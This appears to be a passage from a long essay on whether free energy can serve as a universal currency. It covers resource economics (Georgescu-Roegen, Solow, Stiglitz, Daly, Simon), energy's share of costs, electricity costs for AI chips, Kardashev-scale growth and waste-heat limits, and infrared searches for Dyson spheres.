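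In 1975 he added that thermodynamics limits what technology can achieve. He based this on the Carnot limit on heat engines, which no invention can overcome. He applied the idea to oil extraction, but Couix finds that it doesn't fit there because the energy spent on drilling never turns into the oil. The Carnot limit also doesn't determine what people will pay for the work an engine does, so on its own it limits the physical scale of an economy but not the value of its output.

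Georgescu-Roegen called the Earth a closed system, which exchanges energy with its surroundings but practically no matter. Some critics say he mistook it for an isolated system, which receives no energy. Jackson discusses a recent version of this charge in *How the light gets in*. The charge is unfair, because Georgescu-Roegen wrote at length about sunlight. He thought minerals were scarcer than sunlight, because sunlight will keep arriving for billions of years at a rate nobody controls, whereas people can dig up minerals as fast as they like.

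### Does matter wear out?

This led to his most disputed idea, that some of the material scattered as coins, tyres and machine parts wear away is lost for good. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he attacked the "energetic dogma" that only energy matters and insisted that "matter matters, too". He came to think that the loss of matter should be a fourth law of thermodynamics. If he was right, free energy could not be a universal currency, because no amount of it could recover the lost matter.

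Physics does not support such a law. Suppose each copper atom is mixed with a billion other atoms. Picking it out reduces its entropy by about 30 bits, which takes at least 30 times kT ln 2 of work. At 300 kelvin this comes to 0.8 million joules per kilogram of copper, only about an eighth of the minimum needed to extract a kilogram of iron from its ore.

Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, concluded that the second law does not rule out total recycling if there is an outside source of free energy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material. The stockpile is necessary because recovery is slow. If recyclers recover 1 per cent of a waste heap each year, they will keep up with new waste only when the heap holds a hundred years' worth.

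Kåberger and Månsson (2001), in *Entropy and economic processes*, likewise argued that solar energy could recover dispersed elements. They calculated that human activity creates very little entropy compared with natural processes in the air and on the ground. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, about one part in 6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Even with plenty of energy, it can still be hopeless to recover materials such as copper once they are scattered, unless someone invents a way to pick out the atoms without crushing all the rock around them. Ordinary rock with one copper atom in a billion contains a kilogram of copper in every 330,000 tonnes. Crushing that much rock at 10 kilowatt-hours a tonne, a typical figure for ore, would take about 15 million times the thermodynamic minimum work of separation. Diluting copper from one atom in a thousand to one in a billion only triples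 that minimum, but it multiplies the amount of rock to be crushed by a million.

### Capital in place of resources

*The Limits to Growth*, a report of 1972, used computer simulations to warn that depletion and pollution could bring about a collapse. The economists Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz disagreed with it, and in 1974 each published a model of an economy that lives on a finite stock of resources. Solow's used the production function

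Q = K^α R^β L^γ, with α + β + γ = 1.

Q is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, R is the flow of resources taken from the stock, and L is labour. The exponents give each input's weight. If β, the exponent on R, is 0.05, using 1 per cent more resources raises output by about 0.05 per cent.

This economy produces nothing without resources, but any resource flow, however small, can support any level of output if there is enough capital. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.05, doubling the capital allows the resource flow to fall to one sixty-fourth of its original level with no loss of output.

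Solow proved that a constant population can maintain a constant level of consumption forever if and only if α is greater than β. If the economy adds the same amount of capital every year, capital K grows in proportion to time t. Resource use R must then shrink as t^(−α/β) to keep output constant. Total resource use over all future time is finite only if α is greater than β.

Stiglitz added population growth at a rate n and technical progress that raises output at a rate λ. Consumption per person can then hold steady if n is less than λ/β. With β at 0.05 and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, progress of just over 0.05 per cent a year is enough.

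These results depend on the shape of the function. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Solow's function. If it is ½, the function becomes

Q = 1/(a/K + b/R + c/L),

where a, b and c are constants. Output can now never exceed R/b, even with endless machines and workers, so a shrinking resource flow must eventually bring output down. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates from past data that put the elasticity above 1. Stiglitz conceded that pessimists might expect it to fall as resources became scarcer, and Couix points out that data from times of plenty cannot show whether it will.

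### Daly's cake

Georgescu-Roegen criticized these models in 1979 and got no real answer in his lifetime. After his death, his former student Herman Daly edited an issue of the journal *Ecological Economics* about Georgescu-Roegen's work and contributed a paper attacking Solow and Stiglitz by name. *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (Costanza, 1997) explains that the journal saw this as a good opportunity for the two economists to respond.

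Daly compared Solow's function to a recipe in which a cook can make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using larger bowls. He argued that machines and workers transform materials and cannot replace them.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not by weight. A drinks can holds as much as it did a few years earlier but contains far less aluminium, and a pocket calculator does the work of heavy machines. He also said the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that nobody took their infinite future seriously. But Solow's 1974 paper had asked what an economy could keep up for ever, and several contributors thought Stiglitz had invented the time limit to escape the criticism.

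Solow answered that the entropy law was of "no immediate practical importance" for modelling a brief moment in a small corner of the universe. Daly replied that the law has consequences every day, since nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Daly was plainly right about this. But his cake argument relies on the conservation of mass, so it would work equally well in a world with unlimited free energy.

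Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, because neither connected physical quantities to economic value. Part of the question can still be answered. A human body needs about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need at least 8 × 10¹¹ watts, whatever technology they have. They cannot live on an energy supply that shrinks towards zero, so Solow's result can apply to the real world only if R stands for coal, oil and minerals and excludes sunlight, which keeps arriving. In 2009 Solow wrote that it was "more realistic" to think about the very long run as a switch to renewable energy.

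Nobody has found a minimum amount of free energy per unit of value for services such as calculation. Stiglitz's optimism is therefore reasonable for the parts of an economy where people pay for answers, music or advice, but much less reasonable for heating, food and steel.

### Simon's master resource

Simon started from a premise close to the idea of a universal currency. He wrote in *When Will We Run Out of Oil?* that "energy is the master resource" because it lets people turn one material into another. A shortage of metal, fresh water or fertilizer then becomes a shortage of energy, because with cheap enough energy people can mine low-grade ore, desalinate seawater and make fertilizer from air.

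He did not think energy would run short either. He argued that even oil is not finite in any useful sense, since people can make it from other materials. Econlib's introduction to his work describes his broader argument that natural resources are closer to infinite than finite. Nobody can measure the total, because people keep finding new sources and substitutes, some possibly beyond the Earth.

Both men could agree about what happens to a lump of coal, but they disagreed about what people would do next. Georgescu-Roegen saw a stock being used up, while Simon expected rising prices to make people look for more coal, better engines or something to replace both. In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after allowing for inflation. All five were, although one decade of metal prices is weak evidence about the next century.

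Simon's argument fails if energy stays expensive or if nobody knows how to make the conversion. He accepted the second point. Although he was the best-known advocate of energy as the master resource, he thought the ultimate scarce resource was people, with their skill and imagination. In the copper example, cheaper energy would make crushing the rock only slightly more practical, but a method that avoids crushing it could cut the energy needed by a factor of millions.

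### Olive oil and petrol

If energy is the universal currency, as in Smil's slogan, perhaps prices measure energy. Several writers have proposed this, including the physicist Georg Helm and the sociologist Leon Winiarski.

A litre of petrol and a litre of olive oil each release about 33 million joules when burned. In American shops in the mid-2020s, the petrol cost roughly 1 dollar and the olive oil roughly 10. That is about 3 cents per million joules for petrol and 30 cents for olive oil. Buyers pay more for the olive oil because they want to eat it.

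The price of a good can rise even when its energy content and the energy used to make it stay the same. Drought in Spain ruined olive harvests in 2022 and 2023, and the price of olive oil more than doubled. Oil already in tanks also went up in price, because less oil was available. This counts against a defender's reply that what matters is all the energy used to make a good, including fuel for the tractors and food for the pickers.

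Georgescu-Roegen rejected energy theories of value for a similar reason. He held that a thing must have low entropy to have economic value, but that low entropy is not enough. His example was poisonous mushrooms, which have low entropy but no economic value. Daly also wrote in *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies* that the entropy law does not imply an energy theory of value, and complained that many economists thought it did.

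Even different forms of energy have no fixed rate of exchange. *Energy and Economic Theory* explains that two forms stay close in price when people can convert each into the other with little loss. When the losses are large, conversion goes only one way, and the two trade as different goods. A good gas-fired power station turns about half of the energy in its fuel into electricity. If a joule of electricity sold for less than the price of two joules of gas, the station would lose money on fuel alone and shut down. The price of electricity has no equally simple upper limit, and it can rise well above that level on a cold evening when every power station is already running.

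### A twentieth of the costs

Judged by prices, energy also seems to be a rather minor input. Kümmel, Ayres and Lindenberger, in *Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy*, put its share of total production costs at about 5 per cent. Standard economics treats this share as a measure of energy's importance.

Suppose a firm buys energy at a price p_E per unit and sells its output at a price p. It keeps buying energy until one more unit would add output worth only p_E. Writing ΔQ/ΔE for the extra output from one more unit of energy, this means p × ΔQ/ΔE = p_E. Multiplying both sides by E/(pQ) gives

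(E/Q) × (ΔQ/ΔE) = p_E E/(pQ).

The left side is the output elasticity of energy, the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1 per cent. The right side is energy spending as a share of sales, which equals energy's share of costs if the firm makes no excess profit. So if energy's cost share is 5 per cent, losing a tenth of the energy should reduce output by about half a per cent.

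The physicist Kümmel thinks this is far too low. In *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium of neoclassical economics* (2014), Kümmel and Lindenberger studied Germany, Japan and the United States in the second half of the twentieth century and found that energy's elasticity was much larger than its cost share, while labour's was much smaller. Kümmel's estimates of energy's elasticity over the years have included about 0.35 for the United States and nearly 0.5 for Germany. At those values, losing a tenth of the energy would reduce output by about 3.5 to 5 per cent.

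Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr reached a similar view by measuring useful work, which is the energy a country uses multiplied by the efficiency of its engines, furnaces and lamps. Their model fits American growth from 1900 to about 1975 without the separate term for technical progress that models like Solow's need. But better engines and lamps are technical progress, so the measure of useful work already includes some of what that term would capture.

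If energy's elasticity were seven times its cost share, another dollar spent on energy would bring in about seven dollars of output, so an economist will ask why firms don't buy more of it. Ayres, van den Bergh and colleagues (2013) argue in *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth* that physical constraints limit how far one input can replace another. For example, a motor already running at full power cannot use more electricity.

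This explains well why a sudden loss of energy does so much damage, but it gives little reason to expect much from extra energy. A factory whose motors already run at full power gains nothing from more electricity until it buys more motors. The high elasticities probably describe what happens when energy and the machines that use it grow together.

The statistical evidence is also fragile. Energy use, capital and output have all grown for most of the past century, and two series that grow together can look closely linked when neither causes the other. Richer people also buy more heating and travel, so some of the influence runs from output to energy. *How Dependent is Growth from Primary Energy?* (2014) warns that leaving out important variables can produce spurious results, and that findings vary with the countries and samples used. Its own estimate of energy's weight changed little when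 it included capital, labour and energy efficiency. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show which way the influence runs.

Energy's importance to economic growth may also have changed over time. Two centuries of Swedish data fit a model in which the spread of energy services was the main source of growth until the second half of the twentieth century, when rising labour productivity became more important. Energy's share of costs fell over the same two centuries. More energy helps an economy a lot when energy is scarce, but other factors limit growth in a modern economy that has plenty.

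### Getting more from each joule

Between 1990 and 2024, world output grew about 2.6-fold after inflation, while energy use grew less than 1.8-fold, so energy use per unit of output fell by about a third. In November 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated this fall at about 1 per cent for 2024 and 1.8 per cent for 2025, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the 2010s. World output grows by around 3 per cent a year, so total energy use is still rising.

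Some countries have done better. Britain's economy is over a third larger than in 2000 and uses more than a quarter less energy. Part of the drop in energy use comes from more efficient boilers, lamps and engines, but Britain also imports goods, such as steel, that were made using energy abroad.

Some of the fall comes from the way statisticians count energy. A coal plant that is 40 per cent efficient burns 2.5 joules of coal for each joule of electricity. Statisticians usually count all 2.5 joules, but they count only one for each joule of electricity from a wind turbine. Replacing the coal plant with turbines therefore cuts recorded energy use by 60 per cent, even though customers receive the same amount of electricity.

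These figures show that the ratio of energy to economic value is not fixed, but they do not show that it can fall for ever, as Solow's model requires. A boiler that is 90 per cent efficient can be improved only slightly. A heat pump can deliver several joules of heat for each joule of electricity, but the Carnot limit caps its performance too.

### Electricity for AI

Physics allows more value per joule in computing than in any other activity, and AI data centres are now among the largest buyers of electricity. Even in these data centres, electricity is a modest part of the cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that chips of the B200's generation would sell for 30,000 to 40,000 dollars. A chip that costs 35,000 dollars and lasts five years costs 7,000 dollars a year. Running it non-stop at 1,000 watts, with another fifth for cooling, takes about 10,500 kilowatt-hours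 a year. At 8 cents each, that is 840 dollars, or about 11 per cent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. Including staff, buildings and networks would make the share smaller.

Free electricity would therefore let the owner buy only about 12 per cent more computing for the same money. The price of one chip would pay for more than 40 years of its electricity, but someone with that much electricity still couldn't make a chip without a factory, the machines inside it and engineers who know how to run them.

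Power's share of cost can mislead here too. Suppose a company has a warehouse full of chips waiting for a grid connection. One per cent more power gives it 1 per cent more computing, even though power is only a ninth of the cost, so the company would pay several times the usual price for it. Once every chip is running, more power is worth nothing to the company until more chips arrive.

The company could sell that megawatt and buy chips with the money. Trade like this is the closest free energy comes in practice to being a universal currency, and it avoids many of the physical limits on converting one resource into another. But it works only because someone else has chips to spare and wants either electricity or money from somebody who wants electricity. The trade also doesn't increase the number of chips. If every data centre tried it at once, the price of electricity would fall and the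 price of chips would rise until somebody built another chip factory, which takes years.

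## Do civilizations capture ever more energy, and would astronomers see it?

Shortages of chips or copper can hold an economy back for years, but over centuries people have kept finding ways to use more energy. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson suggested that such growth would eventually lead an industrial civilization to surround its star with orbiting habitats that catch nearly all its light. The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses. Jupiter could supply the building material, but taking it apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Such a structure, now called a Dyson sphere, would have to radiate as much energy as it absorbed, so Dyson advised astronomers to look for objects unusually bright in the infrared.

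In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations into three types by the power they use. Type II uses the output of a star and Type III the output of a galaxy. His Type I was roughly humanity's energy use at the time, but later writers raised it to the power available to a whole planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a continuous version of the scale,

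K = (1/10) log₁₀(P/10⁶ watts),

where P is the civilization's power. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at 0.73.

| Type | Power (watts) | Years from now at 2.3% growth | Years from now at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10¹⁶ | 270 | 620 |
| II | 10²⁶ | 1,290 | 2,940 |
| III | 10³⁶ | 2,300 | 5,250 |

If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would increase tenfold every century and reach the Sun's full output in about 1,350 years. Kardashev assumed growth of 1 per cent a year.

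At either rate, the last row is impossible without faster-than-light travel. Going from Type II to Type III at 2.3 per cent a year takes about 1,000 years. In that time a civilization could reach only the stars within 1,000 light years, which number about 15 million, but Type III needs the power of 2.6 billion Suns. Growth in energy use would have to slow until it was no faster than growth in the volume of space that ships could reach.

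### Two centuries of growth

By Balbi and Lingam's figures, humanity used about 6,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022, a thirtyfold rise that averages 1.5 per cent a year. The population grew about eightfold over the same period, so energy use per person rose about fourfold.

In the 1970s, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner projected that energy use would grow by 7 per cent a year, in line with the data he had. Growth has since slowed to around 2 per cent, according to *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, a 2025 paper by Haqq-Misra and colleagues. At 7 per cent, humanity would be using the Sun's whole output in about 450 years. The paper treats Kardashev's scale as a ceiling on the starlight available to a civilization, not as a forecast of its growth.

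Their earlier paper of the same title (2024) points out that Kardashev found "no reasons" to doubt continued growth because he did not connect energy use with human needs. Haqq-Misra and colleagues built ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now, with different political, economic and technological assumptions. In nine of them, energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's level to about 33 times today's level. In the tenth, artificial intelligences spread through the solar system and energy use passes Type I. The scenarios show which futures are logically consistent, but not how likely they are.

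Energy use might level off well below Type I once a population is stable and comfortable. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) suggests that a civilization would then not have to expand to support itself. It might still want to expand for other reasons, such as defence or curiosity.

### Does evolution favour greater energy use?

Two centuries of growth in energy use might reflect little more than the discovery of coal and oil. *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), by the American mathematician Alfred Lotka, gave a more general reason to expect such growth. Lotka argued that organisms better at capturing energy tend to leave more descendants, so natural selection should increase the total flow of energy through living things as long as some usable matter and energy remain unclaimed.

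Lotka's principle works well for weeds spreading over bare ground, but less well once something other than energy runs short. After more than three billion years of evolution, photosynthesis stores only about a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, because the process is inefficient and many plants lack water or nutrients. Competition can also use energy without capturing much more of it. Forest trees put a lot of energy into tall trunks, mainly to avoid each other's shade, even though a layer of low plants could absorb nearly as much light.

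The principle applies to civilizations only if rivals multiply, pass on their habits and differ in how much energy they capture. A single civilization that controls its region and prevents breakaway groups would face little selection pressure to capture more.

The physicist Jeremy England looked for a reason in physics. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), he considered something that copies itself at a rate g and whose copies fall back into raw materials at a rate δ. Each replication must create at least k ln(g/δ) of entropy, which is about 14k if copying is a million times as fast as falling apart. A replicator that dissipates more can therefore copy itself faster, if nothing else limits it.

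But this is only a minimum, and dissipating more doesn't by itself make anything copy faster. An electric heater, for example, dissipates a lot of free energy without copying itself. England later proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy may gradually settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. This can happen in some systems, but it isn't a general law. In *Low Rattling* (2021), Chvykov, England and colleagues studied groups of small flapping robots and found that they spent most of their time in arrangements where their motion was least erratic, which are not necessarily the ones that dissipate the most.

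### Following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, uses England's work to argue for faster technological growth. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In an early manifesto, he and a co-author argued that thermodynamics favours civilizations that are better at finding and using free energy. They urged people to follow this "will of the universe" and climb Kardashev's scale.

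Physics doesn't support a claim that strong. Under the second law, total entropy can't fall, but it doesn't have to rise as fast as possible. A diamond can stay a diamond for billions of years without violating any physical law. The Sun will burn its fuel at the same rate whether or not anyone collects its light.

Even if physics favoured expansion, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help it along. Iron tends to rust and bodies tend to age, but few people see that as a reason to speed up either process. If dissipation were good in itself, it would be better to burn down a forest than to plant one.

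A defender can still argue that groups which refuse to grow will lose to those that expand. This is Lotka's principle again, and it may well be true where rivals are strong and resources are open to anyone. It gives people a reason to expand if they want their group to survive and expansion is the safest way to ensure that. But it doesn't show that the winners will be worth having, and a group that grows by taking large risks may destroy itself before it wins.

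### Waste heat on a planet

Nearly all the energy that people use soon turns into heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Today this adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have released. Steady growth would change that. Balbi and Lingam use a simple balance between the heat a planet gains and the heat it radiates. The Earth absorbs an average of about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so Q watts of extra heat per square metre multiply its surface temperature by

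(1 + Q/238)^(1/4).

The table gives this formula's results for an Earth that starts at 288 kelvin and gets all its energy from sources that add heat, such as nuclear fusion.

| Warming | Likely effect | Power needed (watts) | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 275 | 630 |
| 42 K | The planet may start losing its water to space | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 370 | 840 |
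| 85 K | The average surface reaches water's boiling point | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 410 | 940 |

The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably bring these dates forward. Even so, it shows that tolerating much more heat would add little time. At 2.3 per cent growth, the dates in the first and last rows are less than 140 years apart. Balbi and Lingam similarly conclude that growth of about 1 per cent a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years of the start of its industrial age.

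*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the boiling point in the last row as its limit and says efficiency cannot bypass it. That is correct if energy use keeps growing. But if people instead used better machines to get more out of the same amount of energy, they would never reach the limit.

Solar power causes less warming than fusion, because the sunlight would reach the planet anyway. It adds heat mainly by reducing the light that the ground and clouds reflect, so each watt causes at most about 30 per cent as much heating. Perfect black panels over the whole planet would collect 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts and warm it by about 27 K.

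Balbi and Lingam put the highest level a civilization can reach on one planet at 0.85 to 0.9 on Kardashev's scale. This looks like a mistake in units. Their formula uses the difference between the most and the least starlight that a habitable planet can receive. For a star like the Sun, that difference is around 900 watts per square metre, which gives a limit of about 1.17. Measuring it in multiples of the Earth's sunlight instead of in watts per square metre gives the lower range. Dangerous warming would begin before a civilization reached the 1.17 limit, near Type I.

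To avoid ruining its planet, a civilization near this limit would have to stop growing, move its industry into space, or shade the planet to make room for more waste heat.

### A shell at the Earth's distance

Moving into space gives a civilization more room to radiate heat, but it still has to get rid of the heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, explains why a Dyson sphere can't simply store what it collects. Consider a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun with the mass of the Earth, which would make it about a centimetre thick. It would receive 64 watts for every kilogram of its own mass. If it kept all that energy as heat, and were made of iron, it would vaporize in about a day and a half. (A solid shell would also be unstable, so a real Dyson sphere would be a swarm of separate satellites.)

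A steady shell must therefore radiate all the energy it uses, whatever it uses it for. A shell of radius R that takes in the star's luminosity L and radiates from its outer surface has a temperature T given by

L = 4πR²σT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At the Earth's distance, T is about 390 kelvin. The Earth itself is cooler because it reflects some sunlight and is a rotating ball, with four times as much surface as the disc that catches the light. At 390 kelvin, the shell would be brightest at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the infrared, whereas the Sun is brightest in visible light.

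An ideal engine between the Sun's surface and this shell could turn 93 per cent of the sunlight into work, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ watts. Better machines inside the shell would get more done with that work, but the shell would glow just as brightly, because the work also ends up as heat.

If the shell were a giant computer, it could erase bits at a rate of

(4/3) × L(1 − T/T*)/(kT ln 2),

where T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same energy would as ordinary heat flowing at that temperature. For the shell at 390 kelvin, this comes to 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ random bits a second. A reversible computer could do many more steps with the same erasures.

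A larger shell would be colder and could erase more bits, but Wright found that doubling the shell's mass raises its rate of computing by only about 19 per cent. He therefore expects builders to prefer small, hot shells if matter is scarce. For a civilization with only enough material for a few satellites, the best orbit is as close to the star as the equipment can tolerate.

Some writers have imagined "Matrioshka brains", computers made of nested shells in which each shell runs on heat from the one inside it. Wright shows that the inner shells add nothing for computing at Landauer's limit, because the total number of erasures depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. Nesting does help with tasks that take the same amount of work at any temperature, such as lifting things. Five ideal shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could together do 3.6 joules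 of work for each joule of starlight. The total can exceed one joule without creating energy because each shell's work turns back into heat, and the next shell can turn part of that heat into work again. The coldest shell would need a radius of about 1,550 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

### Looking for warm galaxies

A civilization that used most of the stars in its galaxy would make the galaxy dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) set out a plan to find such galaxies with NASA's WISE satellite, which had mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths.

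Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in the third paper of that series, reported on about 100,000 galaxies that appeared large enough on the sky for WISE to image as more than points. The only earlier search of this kind had covered about a thousandth as many. They removed artefacts and nearby gas clouds, inspected nearly 76,000 images by eye, and kept 563 unusually red objects. None was a galaxy that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could be above 50 per cent.

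A galaxy can be among those fifty without hosting a civilization, because interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. One of the fifty, Arp 220, is a well-known dusty galaxy that is forming stars very fast. The survey rules out only civilizations that use nearly all of a galaxy's light and give off waste heat at roughly 100 to 600 kelvin. It could easily have missed a civilization that had enclosed a tenth of the stars in its galaxy, which would be tens of billions of stars in a galaxy like ours.

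### Seven candidate stars

Searches of single stars can detect less complete structures. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). They kept the approximately 320,000 that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths, and compared each star's brightness with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres. The modelled spheres had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and blocked at least a tenth of the starlight.

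About 11,000 stars fitted a model to within 0.2 magnitudes (around 20 per cent in brightness). The team then used a neural network to help remove stars in dusty nebulae, rejected weak infrared signals, and inspected the remaining images. Seven stars were left, all small, dim red dwarfs.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the project's third paper, found that the stars themselves look like ordinary mature red dwarfs, which makes the dusty disc of a young star an unlikely explanation. In the Dyson-sphere models that best fit the observations, structures at 100 to 275 kelvin capture 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light.

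However, at its longest wavelength, WISE can't separate objects less than about 12 arcseconds apart, so infrared light from a distant dusty galaxy behind a star can seem to come from the star. Archival surveys contained radio sources close to three of the seven stars, and red dwarfs rarely give off radio waves that strong. In 2025, sharper radio observations showed that one of the sources was an active galaxy in the background.

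*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star. For the project's fourth paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) looked at two of the stars with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. The table combines the findings of both papers with the earlier radio work.

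| Star | What astronomers found | Likely source of the infrared |
|---|---|---|
| A | A radio source almost in line with the star | Probably a background galaxy |
| B | Radio and infrared light centred about 3 arcseconds away | Very likely a background galaxy |
| C | Infrared light centred on a faint object 3.5 arcseconds away | Very likely a background galaxy |
| D | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away in Webb images | Background galaxy |
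| E | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away in Webb images | Background galaxy |
| F | No clear sign of another object | Unexplained |
| G | An active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away | Background galaxy |

The Webb results leave little doubt that most of the infrared light WISE attributed to star D comes from another source. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2 per cent of that light. A shell small enough to have the fitted temperature would sit within a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star, far too close for Webb to separate the two, so any light from the shell would be included in that 2 per cent. Star F is still unexplained, but that is weak evidence for a Dyson sphere, because Ren and colleagues had found no clear sign of contamination around D or E either.

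Suazo and colleagues had expected chance alignments to explain only a few of their candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 would have a suitable galaxy close behind it, and applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this estimate is flawed because some of those stars were detected only with the added light of a galaxy behind them. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, which is too high because other steps in the search would have removed many of them.

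### What finding nothing can mean

The simplest explanation is that no such civilizations are near enough to see, or none are old enough. But even advanced civilizations might not show up in these searches. They might capture only a small share of the available light, because they have few needs or because reversible computers need little energy. Or they might be saving their energy for a colder universe.

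A civilization could use a lot of energy without being bright at the wavelengths WISE covers. A very large shell around its star would be too cold for WISE to detect. The civilization could also send most of its energy away as a radio or laser beam, which carries almost no entropy. By Wright's formulas, an ideal shell at the Earth's distance could beam away 97 per cent of the Sun's power and radiate only 3 per cent as heat, at about 160 kelvin. Other options are to store energy as antimatter or put waste heat into a black hole. Each of these takes extra material or skill, and a civilization would need a reason to do it, so it is less plausible that every civilization hides its heat than that one does.

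The lack of detections counts against the view that civilizations are common and nearly always grow until they use most of a galaxy's light. It may also count against the claim that almost any agent has reason to acquire as much free energy as it can, but how much depends on how many agents there are. If one galaxy in a thousand had a civilization old enough to fill it, and every such civilization did so, Griffith and colleagues should have found about a hundred. If the figure were one in a million, they would have had about a 90% chance of finding none, even if every civilization wanted all the energy it could get. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

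Finding one Dyson sphere would show that someone had wanted a star's worth of energy, but not that agents with most other goals would want the same. Dyson declined to guess at the builders' motives, and thought that one technological society in a million might build almost anything that physics allows.
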